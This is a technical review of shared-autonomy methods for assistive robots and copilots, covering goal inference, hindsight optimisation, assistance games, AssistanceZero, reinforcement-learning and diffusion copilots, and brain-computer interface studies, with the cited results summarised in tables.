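To compute $Q_g$ quickly, Javdani and colleagues assume that the operator is about to let go of the stick and the robot will finish alone. The cost per moment is constant when the arm is far from an object and falls steadily as the arm gets close. If an object can be grasped in several ways, the calculation uses the grasp with the lowest cost. These simplifications let the assistant update its help 50 times a second.

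Far from the objects, the help amounts to a sum of pulls, one toward each object, weighted by probability. If A lies 45 degrees to the left, B lies 45 degrees to the right and both are equally likely, the sideways pulls cancel, leaving a forward pull 71% as strong as the pull toward a single certain goal. If the hand is exactly between the two objects, the pulls cancel completely, and the assistant does nothing until the inputs favour one of them. The robot executes the sum of the operator's command and the assistant's, without a blending weight that would reduce the operator's share. The arm can therefore keep moving after the operator lets go.

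*Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) uses the same averaging rule with squared distance as the cost. This pulls the hand toward the belief-weighted average of the objects' positions, as Genua and colleagues' controller does. With plain distance, if belief is split evenly between two objects, the average cost is the same everywhere on the line between them, so the rule doesn't pull the hand toward the middle.

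### Only the operator's inputs count as evidence

Dragan and Srinivasa's path formula has the same flaw as Jain and Argall's distance signal because it counts the assistant's own movements as evidence of the operator's goal. Suppose goals A and B are both 10 cm from the hand, each centimetre of movement adds 1 to the path's cost, and the belief in A is 0.6. The operator lets go of the stick, and the assistant moves the hand 2 cm toward A while its distance to B stays about the same. The formula multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so the belief in A rises to 0.92 without any input from the operator.

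Javdani and colleagues avoid this by judging each input separately, at the position where the operator gave it:

$$P(\text{inputs} \mid g) \;=\; \prod_t P(u_t \mid x_t, g)$$

How the hand got to $x_t$ no longer matters. If the operator pushes toward B after the assistant has carried the hand toward A, the push counts as evidence for B. Mullen and colleagues adopted the same rule to keep the robot from "learning from itself".

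Even with this rule, the assistant's own movements can affect its belief about the goal. Under the cost function above, an object becomes more probable when the hand stays close to it, even if the operator isn't pushing toward it. If the assistant brought the hand there by mistake and the operator hesitates, the belief can still move in the wrong direction. The model also doesn't account for how people react to help. Someone may push against the arm because it is heading for the wrong object or because it is moving too fast, but in the calculation both count as steering toward something else.

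### Grasping and eating

Ten people with experience in robotics tried the assistant on a simple grasping task, using one joystick for horizontal movement and another for height. They grasped a canteen, a block and a cup once each with the new method and once each with predict-then-blend. They were significantly faster with the new method (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks significantly less (p = 0.021). The advantage was largest in the trials that took longest with blending.

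Even so, they felt significantly more in control with blending. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method), but with ten people this was not significant. One participant said they had become faster with practice but still disliked the feeling that the system "has a mind of its own".

The recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked the new method let the robot do most of the moving and only nudged it toward the right object. One person gave no input in one of the three directions of movement, because the assistance always covered it. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, apparently because they wanted to approach the object differently, but they were still faster with the new method.

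In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) then chose a task that is hard to do by hand. They recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22. Each participant used a two-axis joystick with three modes to line up a fork above one of three bites of food. They did this five times with each of four methods: steering alone, predict-then-blend, the POMDP method, and full autonomy, in which the robot picked the bite itself.

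| Compared with the POMDP method | Steering alone | Predict-then-blend | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | lower | lower | no significant difference |
| Time | longer | longer | shorter |
| Mode switches | more | more | no significant difference |
| Joystick input | more | more | less |
| Feeling of control | stronger | stronger | weaker |
| Preference ranking | no significant difference | worse | no significant difference |

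The differences in time were large and clear (p ≤ 0.001), but the difference in success between the POMDP method and blending was only just significant. Eight of the 22 people never had to switch modes with the POMDP method.

Surprisingly, blending was not significantly better than steering alone in success, time or mode switches. On average, it was helping for only 31% of the time, and its confidence took 29.4 seconds to first reach the threshold. By then the operator had done the difficult part, turning the fork downward, which is the same for every bite. This time people liked the POMDP method more than blending, even though they again felt less in control. The most likely explanation is that steering alone was easy in the grasping task but tedious in this one, so help was worth more.

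The comparison is somewhat unfair to blending, however. Javdani and colleagues measured the blending assistant's confidence by the distance to the nearest target, as Dragan and Srinivasa had done, so it could not help until the hand was close. A blending assistant that used the belief over goals instead might have started earlier, but it would still have had to wait until one bite was clearly more likely than the others, which takes time with three bites on one plate.

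The feeding study also shows a small-scale version of the novel-goal problem. The camera sometimes got a bite's location slightly wrong. Operators could see the error and tried to correct the fork, but the assistant kept moving it back to the wrong spot because the right one was not among its goals. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting such conflicts and reducing the help.

In another study, the same calculation guided a robot with its own task. People tied bows around four boxes while the robot stamped the boxes, and the two could not work on the same box at once. The robot moved toward boxes the person probably did not want next. It spent less time in collision with people and kept them waiting less than a robot that first predicted the person's choice and then committed to a box. Results for total time were mixed, because the other robot could use a better motion planner.

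### Making the next input more informative

In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, Gopinath and Argall (2020) let the assistant gather information about the operator's goal by choosing the joystick's control mode rather than by moving the arm. If two cups stand side by side at the same height, moving the hand sideways shows which one the operator wants, but moving it up or down does not. The assistant should therefore choose the mode that includes sideways movement and let the operator steer.

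To find that mode, the algorithm simulates a push in both directions along each dimension of movement and calculates how the belief would change. It multiplies three numbers based on the goal probabilities shortly after the push: the highest probability, the gap between the two highest, and the sum of the differences between all pairs. It then adds a measure of how fast the probabilities would continue to diverge, and chooses the mode whose dimensions have the highest total. This score is hand-designed and does not solve the POMDP, but unlike hindsight optimisation, it accounts for the value of information.

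Eight people tested it with a joystick that had five modes and with a headrest that had three switches and seven modes. They could press a button at any time to request the most informative mode. With the headrest, this significantly reduced the total number of button presses. With the joystick, people switched modes by hand less often, but the button presses for requests offset the reduction. Neither completion times nor the assistant's average blending weight changed significantly; the weight rose from 0.25 to 0.27. People completed 92.5% of the trials with the feature and 97.9% without it.

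The benefit was modest and limited to the narrower interface, partly because the most informative mode may not be the one the operator needs next. Some participants switched out of that mode before giving a command, so the assistant gained no information about their goal.

Mullen and colleagues ask the operator for input more directly. Their wristband squeezes when the robot is uncertain and vibrates to show which direction of input would help most, while an augmented-reality headset displays the paths to the likely goals. In a study, participants who also had another task to do spent less time on the robot and conveyed their goals more efficiently with both kinds of feedback than with either alone.

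### Motion that shows the inferred goal

A robot that averages over goals favours movements that suit several of them, and the operator cannot infer from these movements which goal the robot thinks is most likely. In the two-goal example, "forward" is the best action when the robot considers both goals equally likely, but it is also the most ambiguous. An operator who cannot tell whether the robot has understood has to keep steering.

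Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, make the assistance easier to read. They score each possible robot action $a$ as if an operator had chosen it:

$$L(a) \;=\; \log P(a \mid x, g^*) \;-\; \log \max_{g \ne g^*} P(a \mid x, g)$$

Here $g^*$ is the most likely goal. If that goal is A, the joystick likelihoods from the two-goal example give "left" a score of 2 and "forward" a score of 0. The assistant chooses the action with the highest sum of $\lambda L$ and a score for progress toward $g^*$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to clarity. A high $\lambda$ makes the arm swing away from the competing object early. If the operator lets go of the stick, the robot takes over completely.

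In a computer simulation with 20 people, two targets lay so close together that the direct routes looked almost identical. Liu and colleagues paused each trial halfway and asked which goal the robot had inferred. Without the clarity term, participants answered correctly 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With it, they were correct in 96% of trials at a medium $\lambda$ and 99% at a high one. Some participants found the high setting too assertive.

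Fifteen people then used a real arm to reach one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With the clearer motion, their control effort fell by 27%, and they rated the robot's behaviour 8.3 out of 10 for intuitiveness, compared with 5.1. The task took 12% longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9, because the arm no longer took the shortest route.

These results come from a setting with two goals that were hard to tell apart, where clearer motion should help most. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot assigns a high probability to the wrong goal. They point out that such an assistant could make its mistakes more obvious but also harder to override. It also loses the main advantage of hindsight optimisation, because it always moves toward a single goal.

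### How hard the exact problem is

Approximations like these are needed because an efficient exact method probably doesn't exist. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (2010), Fern and Tadepalli studied problems in which everything except the operator's goal is visible. They proved that deciding whether an assistant can achieve a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists expect the worst cases to take exponential time.

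The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a formula such as "for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that for every $x_3$ …" is true, where the rest of the formula is a list of conditions on the variables. Each condition becomes a possible goal, and the operator secretly picks one. The operator sets the "for every" variables by flipping a coin, and the assistant sets the "there is" variables. The assistant receives a reward of 1 at the end if the secret condition holds. It can guarantee that reward only if it can make all the conditions hold however the coin lands, which means the formula is true. Anyone who could always find the best assistant could therefore solve every such puzzle.

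In this construction, the operator's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones. The theorem rules out a method that is efficient in every case, but it doesn't rule out good methods for helping a person reach for a cup.

Fern and Tadepalli also describe an easier class of problems, in which the operator can ignore the assistant's offers without penalty. One example is a program that suggests folders when someone saves a file. The assistant considers all goals that fit the operator's actions so far and makes the offer that suits the goals with the highest total starting probability. Each rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining probability. With 1,000 equally likely folders, the assistant therefore makes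 at most nine wrong offers, since ten halvings would leave less than the probability of a single folder. In general, the expected number of wrong offers is no higher than the entropy of the starting probabilities, measured in bits.

This guarantee holds only if operators never do anything unsuitable for their goal. If operators are only noisily rational, a rejected offer no longer rules out half of the possibilities, and the bound does not apply.

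### Operators who take the assistant into account

Javdani and colleagues assume that the operator ignores the assistant. An assistance game drops this assumption. The operator and the assistant both act to maximise the same reward function, but only the operator knows the goal on which it depends, so the operator may choose an action partly to inform the assistant about that goal.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show what can go wrong if the assistant ignores this possibility. A person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes, X or Y, from blocks. At one point, the next block can go on top or at the side. If the person wants X, only the side will do. If they want Y, both places are equally good, so a perfectly rational person working alone would choose the side half the time. When the person puts the block at the side, the belief in X changes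 from $b$ to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} \;=\; \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ was 0.3, it is now 0.46, so the robot finishes Y. Putting the block on top also leads to Y. A person who wants X therefore cannot get it with any move, even though X is in the goal set and the person makes no mistakes. This happens whenever the starting belief in X is below one third, and raising the rationality parameter $\beta$ does not help.

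Lazarski and Fisac model a person who anticipates how such a robot will respond. Someone who wanted Y would put the block on top, which is unambiguous, so a block at the side means X. When each goal has its own distinct action, the assistant knows the goal after one step. Hindsight optimisation assumes exactly this, so its approximation gives the true optimum for these problems. The gain depends on the robot's model of how people choose their signals. Lazarski and Fisac argue that their robot responds better to people's actions even if that model is inaccurate, but the block example is too simple to establish this.

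### A building assistant for more houses than anyone could list

All these methods calculate something for each goal, which is impossible when there are too many goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistance game in Minecraft with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. A person builds a house from ten types of block (counting air) in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it does not see the plan for the house. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose a point for each incorrect one.

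Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains a neural network using rewards, but it failed almost completely. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The reward also depended on the simulated person's actions, which made it hard to tell which of the assistant's actions had been useful. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could give it a reason to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

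AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. To search ahead, a program must know what each move leads to, and here that depends on the hidden goal and on the person. The network therefore has four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take next
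- an estimate of the total future reward
- for every position in the grid, a probability for each type of block in the finished house
- a prediction of the person's next action

The network's third output replaces the list of goals, which would need $10^{400}$ probabilities, with ten probabilities for each of 1,100 positions. These are enough to estimate the immediate reward of placing a block. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.8 at some position, placing stone there earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. The search combines these estimates with predictions of how the person will react. It estimates future reward from games in which the assistant remained uncertain, whereas hindsight optimisation assumes that the goal will be known after the next move. An action can therefore be worth taking because the person's response would reveal more about the goal.

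With a simulated person, the best PPO assistant built 7% of the house and AssistanceZero built 27%. The simulated person needed 200 actions alone and 158 with AssistanceZero, and together they finished more of the house than the person did alone. The trained network did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search and used only the network's first output, so the search mattered mainly for training.

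The simulated person also has to resemble a real one. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the human builder with recordings of five people. Two models learned to build by maximising reward, and one of these was roughly noisily rational. Three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with a search for reward. The table shows both reward-maximising models and the best model of each other kind. Prediction error is the log-loss on the actions people took when they built alone.

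| Builder | Prediction error | Share of house finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only (PPO, roughly noisily rational) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward only (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation and search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-only models built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Imitation predicted actions best, but its small errors accumulated, and it built too slowly. Models that combined the two came close to people on both measures and generally produced the best assistants. The noisily rational model may be adequate for a hand moving toward a cup, but these results suggest that in a long task with thousands of possible actions, people differ from it in many more ways than a single $\beta$ can describe.

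Real people then built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper and with a network trained to imitate expert human helpers. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the human expert and 1.7 for the imitator. They were most impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

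The tests used houses that were not in the training data, so AssistanceZero can help with new goals. But these houses came from the same collection as the training houses, and the network's predictions reflect what houses usually look like. Participants built only houses, and an operator who wanted to build a bridge might get much less help.

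## A copilot trained by trial and error, without a list of goals

AssistanceZero learns from reward, but it still predicts the goal explicitly, block by block. Seven years earlier, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had dropped explicit goal prediction in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call the operator the pilot and the assistant the copilot. Their copilot starts without a set of possible goals, a model of how pilots behave or a model of how the machine moves. They argue that people often find a goal hard to specify in advance but can easily tell whether they have reached it.

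Most of the experiments use Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a small spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. The flags are in a different place each time, and only the pilot can see them. The copilot receives only the craft's position, speed, tilt and leg contact, along with the pilot's latest command, so any information about the landing site has to come from the pilot.

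### Reward instead of goals

The reward has two parts. The first is the same for every pilot and penalises speed and tilt, which are dangerous wherever the craft is going. The second is given at the end of the game, as a large bonus for landing at the intended site or a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen. The copilot can learn from this second part without being given the rule behind it, so in principle the pilot could supply this reward by pressing a button.

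A neural network takes the state $s$ and the pilot's command $h$ and estimates $Q(s,h,a)$, the total future reward, for each of the six actions $a$. Training moves each estimate toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', h', a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next moment, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. This is Q-learning, and a network trained in this way is called a deep Q-network. Reddy and colleagues updated the network only between games, because updates during play would have made the controls lag.

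If pilots who steer left usually want a site on the left, moving left after such a command earns more reward, and the network's estimates come to reflect this. The estimates are in effect averages over the goals that went with that command in training. Hindsight optimisation also averages over goals, but it weights them by an explicit belief that a person can inspect, whereas the copilot's weighting is implicit in the network's parameters.

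### The closest action that is good enough

Always taking the action with the highest estimate would cause a problem. People steer by watching what their commands do, and if the copilot keeps ignoring them, the commands become less informative. The copilot therefore discards the poor actions and executes whichever remaining one is most similar to the pilot's. An action $a$ is good enough if

$$Q'(a) \;\ge\; (1-\tau)\,Q'(a^*)$$

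where $a^*$ is the best action and $Q'$ is the estimate minus that of the worst action. The tolerance $\tau$ (α in the paper, though it is not a blending weight) runs from 0 to 1. Similarity is the number of components, steering and engine, on which two actions agree.

Suppose the craft is falling fast and the pilot steers right with the engine off. The copilot's estimates are 10 for "left, engine on", 7 for "right, engine on", 2 for the pilot's own command and 0 for the other three actions.

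| Tolerance | Lowest acceptable estimate | Executed action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | left, engine on |
| 0.4 | 6 | right, engine on |
| 0.8 | 2 | right, engine off (the pilot's command) |

At 0.4 the copilot corrects the engine and leaves the steering alone. At 0 it flies by itself and uses the pilot's commands only as information.

Awkwardly, the rule's threshold for "good enough" depends on the worst available action. If one of the other three actions were disastrous, with an estimate of −90, the threshold at a tolerance of 0.4 would fall to −30. The pilot's command would then pass unchanged, although it is no better than before.

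### Simulated pilots

Reddy and colleagues first paired the copilot with programs that fly badly in different ways. The laggy pilot can fly but repeats its previous command 85% of the time, so it holds each command for about an eighth of a second on average. The noisy pilot takes a random action 30% of the time. The signalling pilot fires the side thruster that pushes toward the site and never uses the main engine.

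| Pilot | Success alone | Success with copilot | Crashes alone | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 29% | 75% | 19% |
| Noisy | 15% | 24% | 70% | 16% |
| Signalling | 0% | 6% | 100% | 65% |
| No input | – | 3% | – | 16% |

Without a pilot's input, the copilot landed at the right site in only 3% of games, so the laggy pilot and the copilot did better together than either did alone. The copilot reduced crashes much more than it increased successful landings. In about half of its games with the laggy pilot, it kept the craft from crashing but the pair did not complete the landing. A program that could see the flags and had no handicap succeeded 72% of the time.

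The best tolerance was about 0.5 for the laggy and noisy pilots and 0 for the signalling pilot, whose commands are useful hints but would cause a crash if executed directly.

### Three ways to read the pilot's commands

If somebody does have a list of goals, the copilot can use it. Reddy and colleagues compared three versions on the laggy pilot:

- Bayesian inference with a noisily rational likelihood, which passes the most probable landing site to the Q-network
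- a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next and learns to predict the site from recorded flights labelled with the true one
- the pilot's raw command, with no explicit prediction

Bayesian inference worked best because the laggy pilot behaves enough like a perfect one for the noisily rational model to identify the site accurately. Both versions with explicit predictions beat the raw command, by a margin that depended on the tolerance. Reddy and colleagues therefore recommend Bayesian inference when an approximately correct model of the pilot is available, and supervised prediction when the goals are known but the pilot's behaviour is not.

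The first recommendation has direct support. The second is more of an extrapolation, since the comparison did not include a pilot who violates the Bayesian model, such as the signalling pilot. The versions also differ in memory as well as in their knowledge of the goals. Bayesian inference and the recurrent network use all the commands so far, whereas the raw version uses only the latest, which may explain some of its disadvantage. However, Reddy and colleagues found that the version without memory worked better in practice on their tasks.

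### A copilot trained with one pilot and tested with another

Even without an operator model, the copilot is biased toward the operators it trained with, because it learns what commands mean from whoever flies during training. Reddy and colleagues trained four copilots and tested each with every kind of pilot for 100 games. The table shows the success rates.

| Copilot trained with | Tested with no input | Signalling pilot | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot |
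|---|---|---|---|---|
| No input | 2% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Signalling pilot | 18% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Laggy pilot | 0% | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Noisy pilot | 10% | 10% | 38% | 21% |

The signalling pilot never succeeded with a copilot trained on the laggy pilot, but succeeded in 46% of games with one trained on its own signals. That copilot reached the right site 18% of the time with no input at all, presumably by luck, so the signals account for the rest. (The matched pair managed only 6% in the earlier test. Reddy and colleagues adjusted the reward to suit this pilot when they tested tolerances, and may have done so here too.)

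The choice of copilot hardly mattered for the laggy pilot. Its success rates range from 29% to 38%, and with 100 games each, differences of that size could be chance. This pilot's commands mostly point the right way, so any copilot that keeps the craft stable will help. For the noisy pilot, a mismatched copilot was apparently worse than none. It succeeded in 4% of games with the copilot trained without input, compared with 15% when it flew alone in the earlier test.

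This is another case of model mismatch, but it is harder to fix than in a Bayesian filter, where someone can inspect the likelihood and change $\beta$. The copilot's assumption about the operator is spread through its network, so correcting it requires more training with the actual operator.

Newer copilots may be less sensitive to a change of pilot. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) repeats this kind of test with a copilot that learns a correction to add to the operator's command. Its performance stayed high with simulated pilots it had not trained with, including laggy and noisy ones.

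### Twelve players and four drone pilots

Twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with the copilot. Reddy and colleagues had first trained the copilot without a pilot, then adjusted it on data from each player, which saved the players much of the training time. They also strengthened the craft's legs, because the standard game was too hard. The tolerance was 0.6 while a player pressed a key and 0 otherwise.

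Every player landed successfully significantly more often with the copilot and crashed significantly less often. The pairs both succeeded and crashed more often than the copilot did alone. Players found that the copilot was especially good at preventing crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and that it stabilized the flight so much that it slowed the descent.

In a more realistic test, four people flew a real quadrotor drone, seeing only the view from its camera. They had 30 seconds to land on a pad with the camera pointing at a given object, such as a red chair or a door. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot wanted to film. As a group, the pilots succeeded significantly more often with the copilot than without it, but Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because so few people took part.

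The settings in this study also left little need for inference. The tolerance was 1 while the pilot pressed a key, so the copilot never altered a command, and 0 when the pilot let go. People sensibly turned the camera toward the object first and then let the copilot fly to the pad. The copilot could then succeed just by leaving the camera pointing the same way, without working out which object the pilot had in mind.

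### The price of fewer assumptions

The copilot can aim for any landing site, since no one has to list the sites, but it needs a reward and a great deal of practice. Training took 236 games with the laggy pilot and 800 with the signalling one. At up to 20 seconds a game, 800 games could take more than four hours, which is a long time for a person to play. The reward also limits which goals the copilot will help with. Because it penalises tilt, the copilot will treat a player's attempt to fly a loop as bad flying.

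The inferred goal is also hidden, so the system has no probability to show the operator and no measure of confidence for deciding when the copilot should hold back. But a pilot who changes their mind does not have to cancel out earlier commands, because the network receives only the latest one.

Reddy and colleagues concluded that inferring intent will generally require memory, and that copilots should account for how users adapt to them. *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Reddy, 2022) presents the model-free copilot alongside a method that makes much stronger assumptions and treats people's mistakes as sensible choices based on wrong beliefs about how the machine moves. From people's play in Lunar Lander, this second method inferred that they were flying as if the game ran more slowly than it does. Correcting for this also raised their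 success rate.

### Learning from good flights instead

Later work tried to remove the need for practice with a pilot. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) point out that people cannot fly the thousands of games that reinforcement learning requires, so researchers train copilots with simulated pilots. If the simulation is wrong, the copilot may not suit real people. They also object that a good reward is difficult to write. Their copilot instead learns from recordings of successful behaviour that have had the goal removed.

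It uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In training, the researchers add random noise to an expert's action and the network learns to estimate the noise. To generate an action from scratch, such a model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. Yoneda and colleagues start from the pilot's command $h$ instead, and add only some noise:

$$\tilde a \;=\; c_k\, h + \sqrt{1-c_k^2}\;\epsilon$$

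Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $c_k$ shrinks from 1 toward 0 as the number of steps $k$ grows. The model then removes noise for the same number of steps, which pulls the command toward something an expert might have done in that state. The diffusion ratio, which is the share of the 50 possible steps used, sets how much the copilot changes the command. In Lunar Lander it was 0.4, or 20 steps.

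Too much noise erases the pilot's intention. Suppose experts in a given position push fully left (−1) or fully right (+1) equally often, and the pilot pushes gently right, at 0.2. An ideal noise-removal process ends at "left" about 26% of the time if the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and 44% of the time if it has a standard deviation of 1. Yoneda and colleagues saw the same effect in a task with two goals. As the ratio approached 1, the movements became smooth and efficient but went to each goal about half the time, even though the pilot always wanted the left one.

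At suitable ratios, the copilot helped people considerably. Seventeen players landed successfully in 1.8% of games when playing alone and in 32.4% with the copilot. Fourteen other people used a real robot arm to place a ring on one of two posts. With the copilot, their success rate rose from 89% to 100%, and they needed about a third fewer steps.

The approach still relied on a reward in three of the four simulated tasks, because the "expert" was a program that had been given the goal and trained by reinforcement learning. In Lunar Lander, this program supplied ten million recorded steps. The approach is more attractive where people can give the demonstrations instead.

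### Intervening only when every goal benefits

A diffusion copilot changes every command, including good ones. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) added a test for when the copilot may act. They use an expert program's $Q$ estimates to compare the copilot's action with the pilot's for each possible goal. The copilot takes over only if its action is better for every goal. In the two-goal example, the pilot's push to the right is worse than "left" for goal A but better for goal B, so it goes through. A command that would flip the lander is bad wherever the pilot wants to land, so the copilot replaces it.

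Eight people played a version of Lunar Lander with nine possible landing zones, without knowing which kind of help they had:

| | Landed in the right zone | Landed elsewhere | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 14.0% | 0.2% | 85.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion copilot | 68.2% | 14.4% | 3.6% | 13.8% |
| Diffusion copilot with the test | 91.7% | 0% | 8.2% | 0.1% |

The diffusion copilot by itself often landed safely in the wrong place or kept people from landing at all. With the test, crashes were somewhat more common, but there were no landings in the wrong place. Participants also felt their commands had more influence.

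The diffusion copilot had a worse problem in a second task, Reacher, where a simulated two-joint arm has to touch targets that can appear anywhere within reach. An expert program hit 18.8 targets a minute alone but none with the copilot, presumably because the copilot could not infer the target's exact position from the commands. With the test in place, the expert's rate stayed at 18.8, and a noisy pilot's rate rose from 1.6 to 3.3.

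The improvement comes from reintroducing goals. McMahan and colleagues' method requires a set of possible goals to check and an expert that can evaluate actions for each. But the set can be very broad, because the copilot never has to pick one goal from it.

Another option is to let the operator choose when to use assistance. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026), clinicians steered instruments through a laboratory model of blood vessels with several kinds of AI help. More autonomy did not consistently improve performance or acceptance. Clinicians particularly valued a mode that let them hand over sections of the route they had chosen.

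### Faster copilots and longer plans

Removing noise step by step takes time. In *FlashBack*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to jump straight to the end result. This network is called a consistency model because it learns to give the same answer from any point along one noise-removal path. In Lunar Lander, it cut the computing time per action from 10–19 milliseconds to about 1 or 2. Because the path contains no fresh randomness, the command should also end at the nearest expert action. In the example above, a gentle push to the right would always become "right".

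Sun and colleagues assume that the pilot's command is an expert action plus bell-shaped random noise of a chosen size. This assumption defines a likelihood, so the method brings back a simple operator model. The model suits an operator with a trembling hand better than one who makes systematic errors.

The method also helps with more precise tasks. It raised a noisy simulated pilot's success rate from 17% to 57% at inserting a charger with half a millimetre of clearance, a task at which the older diffusion copilot never succeeded. Ten people also used a real arm to insert pegs, seeing it only through a side camera. They succeeded in 50 of 60 trials with the copilot (83.3%) and 40 of 60 without it (66.7%). Two operators recorded the training data in an hour.

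The same two simulated handicaps appear in all four studies of Lunar Lander:

| Success in Lunar Lander | Noisy pilot alone | With copilot | Laggy pilot alone | With copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, 2018 | 15% | 24% | 15% | 29% |
| Yoneda and colleagues, 2023 | 21% | 68% | 21% | 75% |
| McMahan and colleagues, 2024 | 21% | 83% | 61% | 100% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 26% | 89% | 40% | 91% |

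The controls, landing sites and severity of the handicaps differ from row to row, so small gaps in the results mean little. The jump after 2018 is too large to dismiss, but easier versions of the task may account for part of it.

Recent systems also add the memory that the 2018 copilot lacked. *DiSCo* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion to plan a whole sequence of actions. It keeps the pilot's recent commands fixed as the start of the sequence and generates a continuation that fits them, much as an image generator fills in the missing part of a photograph. The paper reports substantial improvements in simulated driving and robot-arm tasks. Flow matching, a relative of diffusion, learns which direction to move random noise to turn it into a finished action. *SAPS* (2026) describes one such copilot, Assistron, which uses the operator's commands to guide the flow inside a ready-made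 robot policy.

### Goals that nobody demonstrated

A diffusion copilot has no goal set, but its demonstrations limit the goals it can assist in much the same way. Yoneda and colleagues state that what the pilot wants must have some probability under the demonstrated behaviour. If the experts only ever go left or right, and the pilot wants an object straight ahead, a strong copilot will turn "forward" into one or the other. The pilot will feel much like Belsare and colleagues' participants, whose assistant kept steering toward the wrong objects. A low diffusion ratio gives the pilot more control but weakens the copilot's corrections. Sun and colleagues warn of a milder version of this problem, in which a copilot trained on very uniform demonstrations rejects safe but unusual movements.

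A related problem is that a clumsy pilot gets into positions that experts never reach, so the demonstrations don't show what to do there. Yoneda and colleagues have no mechanism for handling this, but they suspect that it matters less in practice because each correction brings the machine back toward positions the demonstrations cover.

McMahan and colleagues ran the most direct test of new goals. They trained the expert's value estimates on just five target positions in Reacher, then let targets appear anywhere. With the copilot's help, the noisy pilot hit 2.4 targets a minute, compared with 1.6 without help and 3.3 when the estimates covered all positions. Preventing generally bad actions therefore still helped with new targets, though less. The copilot can still fail if a new goal lies outside the range covered in training. A pilot who wants to land to the left of all nine zones will eventually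 have to steer in a direction that is worse for all of them, and the copilot may then take over.

### A copilot for brain signals

A copilot can contribute more when the operator's signal is noisier. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at UCLA tested this with electrodes on the scalp. One participant was paralysed from the waist down, and three had no motor impairment. A neural network translated their brain activity into movements of a cursor or a robot arm.

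The cursor copilot is based on the 2018 design. It was trained by reinforcement learning over 1.2 million steps, and its recurrent network retains information about earlier movements. Lee and colleagues report that the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times the previous rate with the copilot.

The arm copilot works differently. A camera and an object detector look for things that match the words "small cube" and "cross". When the participant brings the arm within 2.54 cm of a suitable cube or cross, the arm picks up or puts down a block automatically. In one task, participants had to move a single block to a given cross:

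| Participant | Successful trials without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The paralysed participant could also move four blocks into place in about six and a half minutes, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). He could not complete the task without the copilot.

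These gains are large, but they come from one person with paralysis, and the researchers had selected for usable signals. Two other people with paraplegia tried the system for a day, but their attempted leg movements did not produce brain activity that the network could distinguish well enough. Other mental actions might have worked better, but Lee and colleagues did not test any with them. The arm's copilot also depends on a short list of goals again, since it acts only on cubes and crosses, so it would not help a participant put a block down on an empty part of the table.

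## Neural networks that read the goal from video and gaze

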